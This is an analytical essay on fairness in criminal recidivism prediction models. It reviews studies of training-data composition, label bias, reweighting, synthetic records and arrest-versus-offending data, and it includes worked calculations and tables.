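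AUC gives a fairer comparison of how well the model ranks people, since it doesn't depend directly on the base rate. XGBoost ranks White, Black and Asian defendants about equally well, although the White group has 71 times as many cases as the Asian group. It ranks Hispanic defendants least well, although there are more than 100,000 of them. Traffic offences make up 45% of their cases, compared with 17% to 26% in the other groups, which may make the usual predictors less informative. Li and colleagues do not investigate the difference.

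These results provide little evidence about very small samples, because even the Asian group supplied about 8,700 usable training rows. That is plenty for a model with seven inputs and far more than the 200 in the earlier county example.

Native American defendants have the highest false positive rate under both models. With XGBoost it is 32.7%, compared with 20.2% for Hispanic defendants. The gap between Black and White defendants is only 3 percentage points. It is larger in the Broward County data, where their base rates differ by 12 points instead of 6. Ash and colleagues quote a logistic regression on that data with false positive rates of 35% for Black defendants and 17% for White defendants.

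Li and colleagues stress that XGBoost produces larger gaps between groups than logistic regression without being much more accurate overall. The accuracy gain is less than 1 point for White defendants, but 2.5 points for Black defendants and 2.8 for Native American defendants, the two groups with the highest base rates. For these two groups, XGBoost is also more likely than logistic regression to label someone high risk by mistake.

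### Signs of miscalibration

Li and colleagues did not measure calibration. Their figures do allow a rough check, because the base rate and the two error rates together determine how many people with each label went on to reoffend. For the low-risk label, the calculation is

share who reoffended = (base rate × false negative rate) / (share labelled low risk).

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
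|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, labelled low risk | 31% | 36% | 31% | 44% | 28% |
| XGBoost, labelled high risk | 60% | 65% | 58% | 70% | 58% |
| Logistic, labelled low risk | 33% | 39% | 33% | 47% | 31% |
| Logistic, labelled high risk | 63% | 66% | 60% | 72% | 62% |

Native American defendants reoffended more often than White defendants with the same label, and Black defendants did too, by a smaller margin. This doesn't prove miscalibration, since each label covers a wide range of scores and the groups may be spread differently within it. But 47% of the Native American defendants whom the logistic model labelled low risk reoffended, which is hard to explain without miscalibration. Everyone with that label had a score of 50% or less, so a calibrated model could produce that rate only if nearly all of these defendants had scores just below the threshold.

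The more likely explanation is that the pooled model underestimates recorded reoffending among Native American defendants, as theory predicts for a small group whose base rate is higher than its members' recorded facts suggest. The group's scores can be too low even if its false positive rate is the highest. But if court records overstate the group's reoffending relative to that of other groups, the low scores may be more accurate than the records.

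Ash and Marangon come closer to testing calibration. They trained an XGBoost model on about a million of the same cases, from 2005 to 2017, and plotted the reoffending rate by tenth of the risk score for each racial group. Across all defendants, the rate rose from under 20% in the lowest tenth to around 70% in the highest. But they adjusted the tenths for county, year and severity of the charge, so the same tenth can contain different scores in different courts. This makes the chart better evidence that the model ranks people well than that 40% of people with a score of 40% reoffend in every group. Their published error rates for Black and White defendants can't be used as a second test, because they match those of Li and colleagues to four decimal places even though the two studies cover different years.

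### Training on one group at a time

The most extreme way to change a group's share is to train on that group alone or to leave it out. Li and colleagues did this by training a separate model for each race, and published results for Black and White defendants. They intended each model for its own group but also reported its performance on the other group. These are the logistic regression results.

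| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | AUC | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | White | 65.6% | 0.683 | 14.8% | 63.3% |
| All groups | Black | 62.1% | 0.681 | 16.7% | 62.4% |
| White only | White | 65.3% | 0.683 | 12.8% | 67.1% |
| White only | Black | 61.3% | 0.678 | 14.5% | 66.8% |
| Black only | White | 64.9% | 0.674 | 24.7% | 50.4% |
| Black only | Black | 63.6% | 0.683 | 25.3% | 49.1% |

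Models trained only on White defendants are almost as accurate for Black defendants as models trained only on Black defendants. Accuracy for Black defendants is 61.3% with the White-only model and 63.6% with the Black-only model, and the AUCs are almost equal. With XGBoost, the difference is 1.7 points of accuracy and 0.017 of AUC. The models therefore rank Black defendants in much the same way whichever group they are trained on, which supports Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument that representative data matter less when the same facts predict the outcome in every group.

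The composition of the training data hardly changes the AUC, but it does change the level of the scores. The logistic model trained only on White defendants labels 23% of Black defendants high risk, while the one trained only on Black defendants labels 37%. The training data could therefore decide the label for someone near the threshold.

A separate model for Black defendants is 63.6% accurate, compared with 62.1% for the pooled model, a gain larger than the uncertainty in the confidence intervals. The false positive rate rises from 16.7% to 25.3%, and the false negative rate falls from 62.4% to 49.1%. The pooled scores were probably too low for many Black defendants relative to the court records, and the separate model corrects this by giving more of them scores above 50%. With XGBoost, the accuracy gain is only 0.6 points and the intervals overlap, but the false positive rate still rises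 from 24.5% to 29.5%.

If a court used separate logistic models for Black and White defendants, the gap in false positive rates would grow from 1.9 points to 12.5, and the gap in false negative rates from 0.9 points to 18. The gaps would grow because the model used for Black defendants generally gives higher scores than the one used for White defendants. If the court used either model for everyone, the false positive rate would be nearly the same for both groups.

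Li and colleagues conclude that a separate model doesn't necessarily make a minority better off, because the effect depends on how a court uses the label. If a high-risk label leads to prison, Black defendants who would not reoffend are worse off under the separate model. But if the label leads to a place on a useful treatment programme, the pooled model would deny places to more of the people who need them.

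### Five training sets with different mixes

Li and colleagues also tested less extreme changes. They set aside 20% of the cases for testing, then randomly removed Black or White cases from the rest to reach the mix they wanted. They repeated the removal 30 times for each of five mixes. The ratios below are estimates from their published totals.

| Training set | Cases removed | White cases per 100 Black cases | White base rate | Black base rate |
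|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | None | 310 | 40% | 46% |
| Fewer White defendants | White | 32 | 40% | 46% |
| Equal size | White | 100 | 40% | 46% |
| Equal base rates | Black, reoffended | 346 | 40% | 40% |
| Larger base rate difference | White, reoffended | 282 | 34% | 46% |
| Balanced outcomes | White, both outcomes | 100 | 46% | 46% |

The researchers tested each model on two test sets. One had the same altered mix of groups as the training data, as it would if a developer rebalanced a whole file before splitting it. The other was the 20% set aside at the start, with its original mix. The second test is more realistic because a developer can change the training data but not the mix of defendants who come to court.

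The gap between Black and White defendants was largest in the set with balanced outcomes, the only one in which the two groups had both equal numbers and equal base rates. Li and colleagues call this result perhaps surprising and leave the explanation to future work.

Li and colleagues removed cases at random, which may explain why balancing did not close the gap. A group's false positive rate is calculated only from its members who did not reoffend, and removing some of them at random leaves the mix of ages and criminal records among the rest much the same. If Black defendants who do not reoffend tend to have longer records than White defendants who do not reoffend, that difference will remain in the balanced set, and a model that relies on previous offences will still give the Black defendants higher scores. This would also explain why error rates were similar in both test sets. The share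 of people labelled high risk differed between the tests because it depends on how many people in each group reoffended.

It is less clear why balancing made the gap larger. The fixed threshold of 50% may be one reason. Balancing the outcomes means keeping about 37% of the White defendants who reoffended but only 29% of those who did not. This makes the overall base rate higher than in any other set, so the model generally gives higher scores and more people cross the threshold, which can change the size of the gap.

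The Black-only XGBoost model partly tests this idea, since its training data also had a base rate of 46%. It widened the gap in false negative rates from the pooled model's 3.2 points to 4.5, but narrowed the gap in false positive rates from 3 points to 1.3. The threshold is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. A better test would set a separate threshold for each of the five models so that they all label the same share of people high risk.

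Li and colleagues reported accuracy and AUC for these five sets only for all defendants together, so the results cannot show whether adding Black defendants made the model more accurate for Black defendants. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) reports results by group from other data. Raising a group's share there improved the model's performance for that group, or at least did not harm it. But for ethnicity and gender, the model did better for one group at every mix.

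### More data and newer data

To test the effect of total size, Li and colleagues drew random training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 cases, averaging results over 300 draws. Size made no visible difference to the logistic model's accuracy or to its gaps between Black and White defendants. This fits the idea that variance, the part of the error that more cases can reduce, is already small for a simple model of these two groups. With XGBoost, the smallest sets gave the largest gap in false positive rates but the smallest gap in false negative rates, and most of the changes were under 1 point.

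A random set of 1,000 cases would contain about 210 Black defendants but only 44 Native American and 9 Asian defendants. Li and colleagues compared only Black and White defendants, so their experiment doesn't show what happens to groups as small as the other two. Averages over 300 draws also don't show how much individual models can differ, which matters to an agency that trains only one.

The age of the data had a larger effect. Li and colleagues trained models on successive two-year periods and tested each on cases from a later two-year period. AUC stayed fairly stable, but the gap in false positive rates between Black and White defendants fell from about 8 percentage points for the earliest period to less than 2 for the latest. When they tested all the models on the same cases from across the whole period, those trained on older data still had much larger gaps. For logistic regression,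 the gap in false negative rates reversed in the later years.

Recorded reoffending and the differences between groups both fell over the period. The average number of previous offences also differed about fourfold between 2000 and 2018, but Li and colleagues attribute this largely to incomplete early records. In 2000, a defendant with one recorded offence might have had several more missing from the database. A model trained on those cases could give each recorded offence too much weight and then overestimate the risk of later defendants with complete records. If so, the gap partly reflects poor measurement, and adding more cases from 2000 would not help.

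### Race, neighbourhood and type of offence

Adding race as an input widened the gaps between Black and White defendants, while overall accuracy and AUC improved only slightly for XGBoost. This agrees with the results for separate models, which also moved more Black defendants above the threshold. Li and colleagues caution that race could have a different effect in other data.

Adding neighbourhood data had the opposite effect, narrowing the gaps on all four of the study's measures with both types of model. The data were nine census statistics for the defendant's postcode, including median income, population density and the Black share of residents. Such statistics partly reveal race, so they might have been expected to act like race itself. Li and colleagues suggested that neighbourhood data might remove confounding, for example if a model would otherwise attribute the effects of poverty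 to a person's criminal record, but they did not test this explanation.

Most of the gap between Black and White defendants came from criminal traffic cases. For felonies and misdemeanours, the gap was small and was often reversed. Training a separate model on traffic cases reduced the gap for those cases, but using that model for all offences made the overall gap larger.

Ash and colleagues report that about 43% of criminal traffic cases in the file are for driving with a revoked or suspended licence, and another 42% are for driving while intoxicated. Police usually discover a suspended licence by stopping the driver, so these cases may depend more on where and whom officers stop than do cases involving offences that victims report. An average over all offences can therefore hide a problem in the cases whose records are most open to label bias.

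It is uncertain how far these findings apply outside Wisconsin. Li and colleagues note that in an earlier study of the Broward County data, neighbourhood information widened the gaps. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods for reducing such gaps across 44 datasets. Results also varied across datasets, and no method was consistently best. The most useful predictor of how well a method worked was how accurately membership of the protected group could be inferred from the other columns. A developer can measure this before choosing a model.

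## Experiments with missing groups, wrong labels and reweighted data

The Wisconsin experiments changed who was in the training data but not the recorded outcomes, so they can't show whether missing records do more damage than wrong ones. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* by deliberately damaging datasets. They concluded that researchers overemphasise underrepresentation in training data and that wrong labels are the more serious problem.

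### How the researchers damaged the data

Ceccon and colleagues used five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images. One of the tables was the Broward County file, which researchers usually call COMPAS after the tool that scored the defendants. The team trained its own models on the file and did not test the COMPAS tool. In each dataset, it compared a disadvantaged group with an advantaged one, such as Black defendants with White defendants.

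The researchers first set aside a test set. In some experiments they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the remaining data. In others they kept the group but changed 20%, 80% or all of its favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. In COMPAS the favourable outcome is no new offence within two years, so each change amounts to recording a rearrest that never happened. They ran every experiment ten times and never gave the models group membership as an input.

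The COMPAS outcomes in the undamaged test set are still recorded arrests, so they keep any label bias that was in the original data.

The main measure is the gap between the groups' true positive rates. Here, the true positive rate is the share of people with the favourable outcome whom the model predicts to have it. In COMPAS, the favourable outcome is no new arrest, so the rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the model labels low risk. This equals 100% minus the false positive rate, so a 17-point gap between groups in one rate is also a 17-point gap in the other.

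The table gives the gaps in percentage points, for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images. The last column shows how strong the proxies for group are, measured by the AUC of a model that predicts a person's group from the other inputs.

| Dataset and groups | Full data | Group removed | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed | Proxy AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
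| COMPAS, Black and White | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Adult (income), women and men | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult (income), unmarried and married | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Crime (communities), by ethnicity | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (employment), by ethnicity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German (credit), younger and older | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, women and men | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
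| Skin images, dark and light skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

### When a whole group is missing

Completely removing the disadvantaged group changed the gap by two points or less in four of the eight comparisons, including COMPAS. The gap narrowed in two others, and it grew by a statistically significant amount only for women in the Adult census data and in the chest X-rays.

On the Adult data, the logistic model correctly identified 53% of high-earning women when trained on the full data and 41% when trained only on men. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the figure fell from 54% to 34%. Yet removing 80% of the women hardly changed the gap, probably because more than 2,000 women remained. Ceccon and colleagues don't explain the sudden change when all the women were removed. One possible reason is that the census data has a category for "wife", and a model trained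 only on men can learn almost nothing about it.

After all images of women were removed from the X-ray training data, the share of women's conditions that the model found fell from 44% to 39%, while the share for men fell by only one percentage point. Images of women made up 46% of the original data, so removing them also cut the amount of training data by nearly half.

Some of the other results are too noisy to count as evidence that a missing group does no harm. The German credit file has 1,000 applicants, and the test set contains 100 of them. About 19 of those 100 are aged 25 or under, and about 11 of the 19 are good credit risks, so one changed prediction among those 11 moves the younger group's rate by about 9 points.

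### Which group was larger in COMPAS

Ceccon and colleagues list White defendants as 60% of the COMPAS data, but the percentages for Black and White defendants are almost certainly reversed. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives 3,175 Black and 2,103 White defendants, so Black defendants are 60% of the two groups combined.

The two counts add up to 5,278. Ceccon and colleagues prepared their data in the same way as *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020), whose training, validation and test sets also total 5,278. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) reports the same number after keeping only these two groups.

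The outcomes also help check which group makes up 60% of the file. In the 2020 paper's data, 53% of people are coded as having the positive outcome. Ceccon and colleagues report that 61% of White defendants and 48% of Black defendants had no new offence. Those rates average 53% if Black defendants are 60% of the file, but 56% if White defendants are.

The experiment therefore removed three-fifths of the training data and left about 1,700 White defendants. The stable gap is more surprising because the model had lost the larger group. But for the same reason, the COMPAS result doesn't test what happens to a small minority, although a reader of the published percentages would think it does.

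### Why wrong labels hardly moved the COMPAS gap

Changed labels widened the gap in most datasets, often by far more than a missing group did. In Adult, changing 20% of the favourable labels for women raised the gap from 8 to 21 points, as much as removing all the women did. In COMPAS, the gap rose only to 21 points and then fell to 15 when every label was wrong. This looks like an exception, but the false positive rates followed a different pattern.

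| Training data | White false positive rate | Black false positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 15% | 32% | 67% |
| No Black defendants | 12% | 28% | 67% |
| 20% of labels changed | 24% | 45% | 68% |
| 80% of labels changed | 67% | 89% | 58% |
| All labels changed | 78% | 93% | 55% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy among people with a new arrest and its accuracy among people without one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. With every label changed, the model wrongly rated nearly all Black defendants and more than three-quarters of White defendants as high risk. The gap between the groups stayed small because the errors spread to both.

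The effect of the false labels spread to other groups because the model could not tell the groups apart very well (proxy AUC 0.69). A model trained on false rearrests among people with a certain age and record therefore raises the score of everyone with that age and record. The size of the group matters too. Black defendants without a new offence make up 29% of the file, so changing all their labels raises the training base rate from 47% to 76%.

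In Adult, by contrast, the proxies are strong enough for the model to apply the false labels to women alone. When every favourable label for women was changed, the share of high-earning women the model identified fell from 53% to 5%, while the share for men fell from 61% to 60%. Folktables has proxies as weak as those in COMPAS, but its disadvantaged group is only 11% of the data, and both groups' rates fell much less than in COMPAS.

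A third type of model, a support vector classifier, labelled every COMPAS defendant high risk when all the labels were wrong. This made its gap exactly zero, but the model would be useless to a court.

Ceccon and colleagues tested the role of proxies by repeatedly removing the input most closely related to group membership and retraining the model. In the two datasets for which they plot the results, Adult and Folktables, wrong labels widened the gap less as the proxies became weaker. Removing proxies spreads the resulting errors across the groups but doesn't correct the labels. It can also do harm when the labels are right, because proxies partly correct the miscalibration of a pooled model.

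These artificial errors differ from the ones in real court records. The researchers changed randomly chosen labels and recorded false arrests for people who had not reoffended. Unequal policing more often misses offences in one group, and it is concentrated in certain offences and places. The COMPAS inputs were age, sex, seriousness of the charge, previous offences, time in custody and the tool's own category for the risk of violence, but not address. A model that used postcodes could have much stronger proxies, and label bias might then widen its gap as it did in Adult.

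### When badly labelled records are worse than none

Ceccon and colleagues also asked whether a group with some wrong labels is better off in the training data or left out of it. They compared models trained with and without the disadvantaged group after changing 20% of its favourable labels. In six of the eight comparisons, the gap was smaller when they left the group out. It was 13 points smaller for unmarried people in Adult and 11 points smaller for the communities in the crime data.

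Most of these differences are smaller than their standard deviations over the ten runs, so the evidence is weak for any single dataset. The paper's COMPAS results are also inconsistent. Its table for this comparison gives a gap 2 points larger when Black defendants are left out of the training data. But changing their labels cannot affect the result if they are left out, so the gap should be the 16 points found earlier. The gap was 21 points when they were included and a fifth of their labels were changed, so leaving them out should make it 5 points smaller.

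A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean the group is better off, either. In the earlier table, Black defendants also had a lower false positive rate when the model was trained on White defendants alone (28%) than when it was trained on the full data (32%). Whether the lower rate helps them depends, as in Wisconsin, on what a high score leads to.

### Does representation matter less than researchers think?

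Ceccon and colleagues base their claim that underrepresentation is overemphasised on four measures: overall balanced accuracy, the gap between groups in true positive rates, the gap in balanced accuracy, and the gap in the share receiving a favourable prediction. All four use labels assigned by whether a score is above or below a fixed threshold, and none measures calibration.

Theory predicts that a change in the mix of groups will mainly shift the level of the scores. The gap between groups is a poor measure of such a shift because it stays the same if both groups' rates move together. Removing Black defendants from the COMPAS training data lowered both groups' false positive rates by 3 or 4 points, as expected when the group with more recorded reoffending is taken out. The Wisconsin model trained only on White defendants showed the same pattern. Scores for Black defendants in the test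 set were probably too low relative to the arrest records, but nobody checked.

The gap also existed before anyone removed records, as expected given the groups' different base rates, so a more representative dataset is unlikely to close it. The experiments are good evidence that missing records did not cause most of the gap in COMPAS, but much weaker evidence that a model scores a missing group accurately.

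The gap can be misleading, as with unmarried people in the Adult dataset. When the researchers left unmarried people out of the training data, the model identified 37% of the high earners among them instead of 29%, and the gap shrank. But only 7% of unmarried people had high incomes, compared with 45% of married people, so a model trained only on married people is likely to overestimate unmarried people's incomes. That would help it find the high earners among them but make its scores less accurate for the rest.

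Patterns shared by both groups are a plausible explanation for the COMPAS result, as they were for the Wisconsin one. Balanced accuracy stayed at 67% after the removal, so White defendants' records seem to have contained most of the information the model needed for both groups. Ceccon and colleagues did not test this explanation by comparing separate models fitted to each group. The violence category also complicates the explanation, because this input comes from an existing tool and so gave the model information from outside its training data.

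Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, proved that under certain conditions uneven group sizes create a gap in true positive rates, which grows at least in proportion to how far the large group's share exceeds one half. The main condition is that, among people just below the decision threshold, members of the small group have the outcome more often than members of the large group with the same recorded facts. In a simulation with equal base rates, they cut the small group from 3,000 of 6,000 training records to 60. The gap generally grew, while overall accuracy stayed fairly steady.

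So the two papers don't conflict if the groups in most of Ceccon and colleagues' datasets shared a pattern. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They recommend that developers who have few good records of a small group use them to test a model rather than train it. That makes sense for a simple model when the groups share a pattern.

### Reweighting the records

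A developer who can't collect better data may try to adjust the data at hand. Reweighting keeps every record but changes how much each one counts in the fitting. In 2012 Kamiran and Calders described a version that leaves the labels alone. The weight of a record depends on the person's group and outcome:

weight = (share of records from the group × share of records with the outcome) / (share of records with both).

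The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have a given group and outcome if the two were unrelated. Combinations that are more common than this get a weight below 1, and rarer ones get a weight above 1. The weights for the 100 defendants in the first example are as follows.

| | A, rearrested | A, not rearrested | B, rearrested | B, not rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 22 | 48 | 14 | 16 |
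| Number if unrelated | 25.2 | 44.8 | 10.8 | 19.2 |
| Weight | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 1.20 |

After weighting, both groups have a rearrest rate of 36%, but the weights still add up to 70 in group A and 30 in group B. The method removes the difference in base rates without correcting a shortage of records from B.

The effect of reweighting on the scores depends on whether group is an input to the model. If it is, the weights lower the calibrated score for high scorers in B from 60% to 49% (9.3 of a weighted total of 18.9) and raise it for high scorers in A from 60% to 65%. If the model's only input is whether someone was a high or a low scorer, the high score falls only to 57% and the low score rises from 20% to 22%.

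With group as an input and a threshold of 50%, all 20 high scorers in B would fall below the threshold. Eight of them had no new arrest and would no longer be wrongly labeled. The other 12 did have a new arrest, and the model would now miss them.

### How reweighting moves errors between groups

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in simulated data with accurate labels. Each dataset had 10,000 people, two groups and an outcome that depended on three facts and on group membership. Group B's base rate was always 10%. Group A's was 7%, 10% or 13.5%, and the group made up either a fifth or half of the people. They trained models on 70% of each dataset, with and without the weights, and repeated the process 3,000 times.

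Reweighting raised the false negative rate most for a small group with a high base rate. When group A was a fifth of the data and had a base rate of 13.5%, its false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. When the group with the higher base rate was the majority, its false negative rate rose by only 2 percentage points.

Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups from 10.3 points to 2.1. But about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the small group, and the rest from missing fewer in the large one. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap would have seen an improvement and no sign of the additional missed cases in the small group.

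Ionescu and colleagues found the same pattern with all six types of model they tried. The small group's false negative rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points. A decision tree had almost no gap before reweighting and a gap of 4.3 points afterward.

A formula explains why the small group moves most. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). For a logistic regression that includes group membership, the weights change the log-odds of everyone in a group by

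shift = log-odds of the overall base rate − log-odds of the group's base rate.

The overall base rate here is 0.2 × 13.5% + 0.8 × 10% = 10.7%, so the shift for the small group is −2.12 − (−1.86) = −0.26. The shift is smaller for a large group because the overall rate is closer to that group's own rate. For example, the shift is only −0.07 for a majority with a base rate of 10% when the minority's rate is 7%. The formula is exact only in large samples and if the model has the right form.

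### When a high score is a penalty

Ionescu and colleagues were thinking of medicine, where a missed case can leave a patient without treatment. In a bail hearing, a high score can lead to detention, so the same shift would have nearly the opposite meaning for the people scored.

In the simulation, the share of the small group with a positive prediction fell from 12.6% to 11.1%, or 154 fewer people per 10,000. Of these, 82 had the outcome and 72 did not. If the prediction were "high risk", the 72 would avoid an unjustified label, but the 82 would avoid one that the records support. That would be worse for anyone those 82 go on to harm, and for the 82 themselves if the label would have brought them help.

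The correction also shifts high-risk labels from the small group to the large one. In a population of 10,000, about 31 fewer people in the small group and about 34 more in the large group would be labeled high risk. A defendant in the large group could then face detention because of a correction to the small group's scores.

The weights remove the whole difference in base rates between the groups, whatever its cause, so whether the correction is right depends on why the rates differ. If the two groups reoffend equally often and police catch more of the small group's offences, the weights undo some of the label bias, though they can't recover offences that police missed in both groups. If the difference in reoffending is real, the weights make accurate scores inaccurate.

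The size of the effect in a court tool is uncertain. The simulated outcome was very easy to predict, with an AUC of 0.96, compared with about 0.70 in the Wisconsin data. Ionescu and colleagues also gave the model group membership and made the other inputs independent of it. Court tools usually leave race out, so the weights would have to act through proxies for race. If those proxies are as weak as the ones in COMPAS, the weights may have little effect.

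### Synthetic records

Another remedy is to add artificial records of the kinds of people who are rare in the data. The simplest rule, full balancing, brings every combination of group and outcome up to the size of the largest. In the example of 100 defendants, the largest combination has 48 people, so the developer would add records for 26 rearrested members of A, 34 rearrested members of B and 32 members of B with no new arrest.

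This gives the groups equal numbers and equal base rates, but it raises the base rate in the training data from 36% to 50%. If the new records resembled the old ones perfectly, a model without group as an input would give scores of 31% and 68% to people whose actual rearrest rates are 20% and 60%. An agency that read those scores as probabilities would overestimate everyone's risk.

Ma and colleagues point out that, in a very large sample, perfect synthetic records would have the same effect as reweighting each combination. Any practical advantage over reweighting comes from filling gaps between real records or from using a generator that has already learned from other data. One common method, SMOTE, creates each new record between a real one and a similar neighbour.

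The proposed alternative to full balancing is an adaptive method that sets how many records to add to each combination. It starts with none and tests small changes to one combination at a time. After each change, it trains a model and measures the gap and the accuracy on held-out real records. It keeps the change that narrows the gap most, provided accuracy stays within a set limit of the original, and stops when no change narrows the gap enough.

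In one simulation, the training data had 5,000 people from group A and 4,000 from group B, with base rates of 40% and 25%. These figures are averages over 200 runs.

| Training data | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0 points | 61.9% | 0.77 |
| Full balancing, by weights | 23.6 points | 73.5% | 0.79 |
| Full balancing, SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% | 0.81 |
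| Adaptive, by weights | 16.7 points | 73.1% | 0.81 |
| Adaptive, SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% | 0.82 |

The adaptive method narrowed the gap further than full balancing did, with hardly any loss of accuracy. The large gain in accuracy over the original data is less impressive than it looks, because balancing made the training data resemble the test set. The test set had equal numbers in all four combinations, unlike the defendants a court would see, so half of its members had the outcome, compared with a third of the original training data.

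Ma and colleagues also tried the methods on COMPAS, comparing men with women rather than Black with White defendants. Both kinds of balancing narrowed the gap, and the adaptive method narrowed it more. They treated reoffending as the positive outcome, whereas Ceccon and colleagues treated not reoffending as positive. Equal true positive rates here mean that the model labels the same share of male and female reoffenders high risk. A model can do that by labelling more women high risk, including women who would not reoffend, even though formulas that ignore sex already overestimate women's risk. The published charts show the gap, accuracy and a correlation measure, none of which would reveal that harm.

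Synthetic records can't correct label bias either, because the generator learns from the recorded outcomes. In the simulations, the results also became unstable when the generator had only a few dozen real records from the small group to copy, which is about the number of Asian defendants in the whole Broward County file.

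## Studies comparing recorded arrests with offending

Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 400 commit an offence over the next two years. Police arrest 50% of the offenders in group A and 30% of those in group B, so 200 people in A and 120 in B have recorded arrests. A model perfectly calibrated to arrests will give average risks of 20% and 12%, although 40% of each group offends. Testing the model on more arrests won't reveal this label bias.

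For each group,

arrest rate = offending rate × share of offenders arrested.

If the share of each group's offenders who are arrested is known, dividing the group's arrest rate by that share gives its offending rate, which is 40% for both A (20% / 0.5) and B (12% / 0.3). The result is sensitive to errors in that share. An analyst who believed that police arrested 40% of B's offenders instead of 30% would calculate B's offending rate as 30% and wrongly conclude that A has the higher offending rate.

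Unequal detection also distorts the criminal histories used in a model. If 50% of offences in group A lead to an arrest, and 30% in group B do, three previous arrests represent about six offences in A and ten in B. A model that does not adjust for this difference will rate a person with three arrests the same in either group.

### How researchers estimate what police miss

Researchers have three main sources of data on offences that never led to an arrest. One is the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which interviewers ask a sample of US households about crimes against them, including crimes that nobody reported. Victims who saw the offender also say what race they think the person was. Researchers can then compare the racial mix of the offenders victims describe with that of the people police arrest. This method can't cover murder, drug possession or a burglary that nobody witnessed.

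Other surveys ask people about their own offences. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health covers drug use, drug selling and driving under the influence, and also asks about arrests. Some respondents lie or forget, and household surveys leave out people in prison and many who are homeless. These gaps could matter a great deal, because a few people commit a large share of crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites research on a small group who commit more than 100 crimes a year and are unlikely to be arrested for any one of them. Studies that follow known offenders over time include such people, but mostly cover teenagers in a few places, such as Philadelphia and the Phoenix area.

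The third source is police incident data, which list offences known to the police whether or not they made an arrest. The FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS) has millions of these incidents, with descriptions of the victim and the offender, but it misses the many crimes that police never learn of. Some agencies may leave out incidents that led to no arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high. The data also count a wrongful arrest the same as an arrest of the actual offender. They have no identifier for offenders, so researchers cannot use them to follow one person across offences.

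### Violent offences

Many developers assume that arrests for violence follow offending more closely than other arrests do, and there is good evidence for this. Fogliato and colleagues report that, for the four types of violent crime covered by both victims' accounts and national arrest data, the racial mix of offenders is roughly the same in each. If so, the average chance of arrest per offence must be about the same for Black and White offenders, and Black people's higher share of these arrests would reflect a higher share of the offences. Victims' accounts are valuable evidence because victims describe offenders to interviewers independently of any decision by the police. Officers also have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a serious assault than for a minor offence.

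Recorded arrests can match offending on average even when the match varies widely between places and offences. To look for such variation, Fogliato and colleagues analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded in NIBRS from 2007 to 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. Most Hispanic people are in the White group because police often left the ethnicity field empty.

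| Offence | Incidents | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

For every offence, police arrested a larger share of White offenders than of Black offenders. If these figures are right, arrests for robbery and assault understate offending by Black people relative to White people, at least among incidents that police know about. The usual concern about label bias is that arrests overstate it.

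Much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and White offenders comes from where people live. In Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville, where 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a White one, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan. In South Carolina the cities did not stand out, but agencies with a larger share of Black offenders still tended to make arrests less often.

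Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low arrest rates in such places. Police may put less effort into investigating less serious violence when the victims are Black, or victims and witnesses who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data can't show which explanation is right, and differences in how agencies record crimes could also contribute.

The team then used logistic regression to compare incidents with similar circumstances. White offenders had 3% or 4% higher odds of arrest for assault and 27% higher odds for robbery. The odds did not clearly differ for murder or rape. However, the estimates changed when the researchers gave more weight to particular kinds of incident. When the victim was White, White offenders usually had a higher chance of arrest, but this link was weaker or reversed when the victim was Black. The researchers concluded that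 no single number can describe the effect of race on arrest.

The lower arrest rates for Black offenders seem to conflict with the victim survey, which suggests roughly equal chances of arrest. One possible reason is that the survey includes crimes that nobody reported to the police. Fogliato and colleagues note that people generally report crimes against Black victims more often, and since most violence is between people of the same race, more reporting could offset fewer arrests per report. The 16 states are also not representative of the country.

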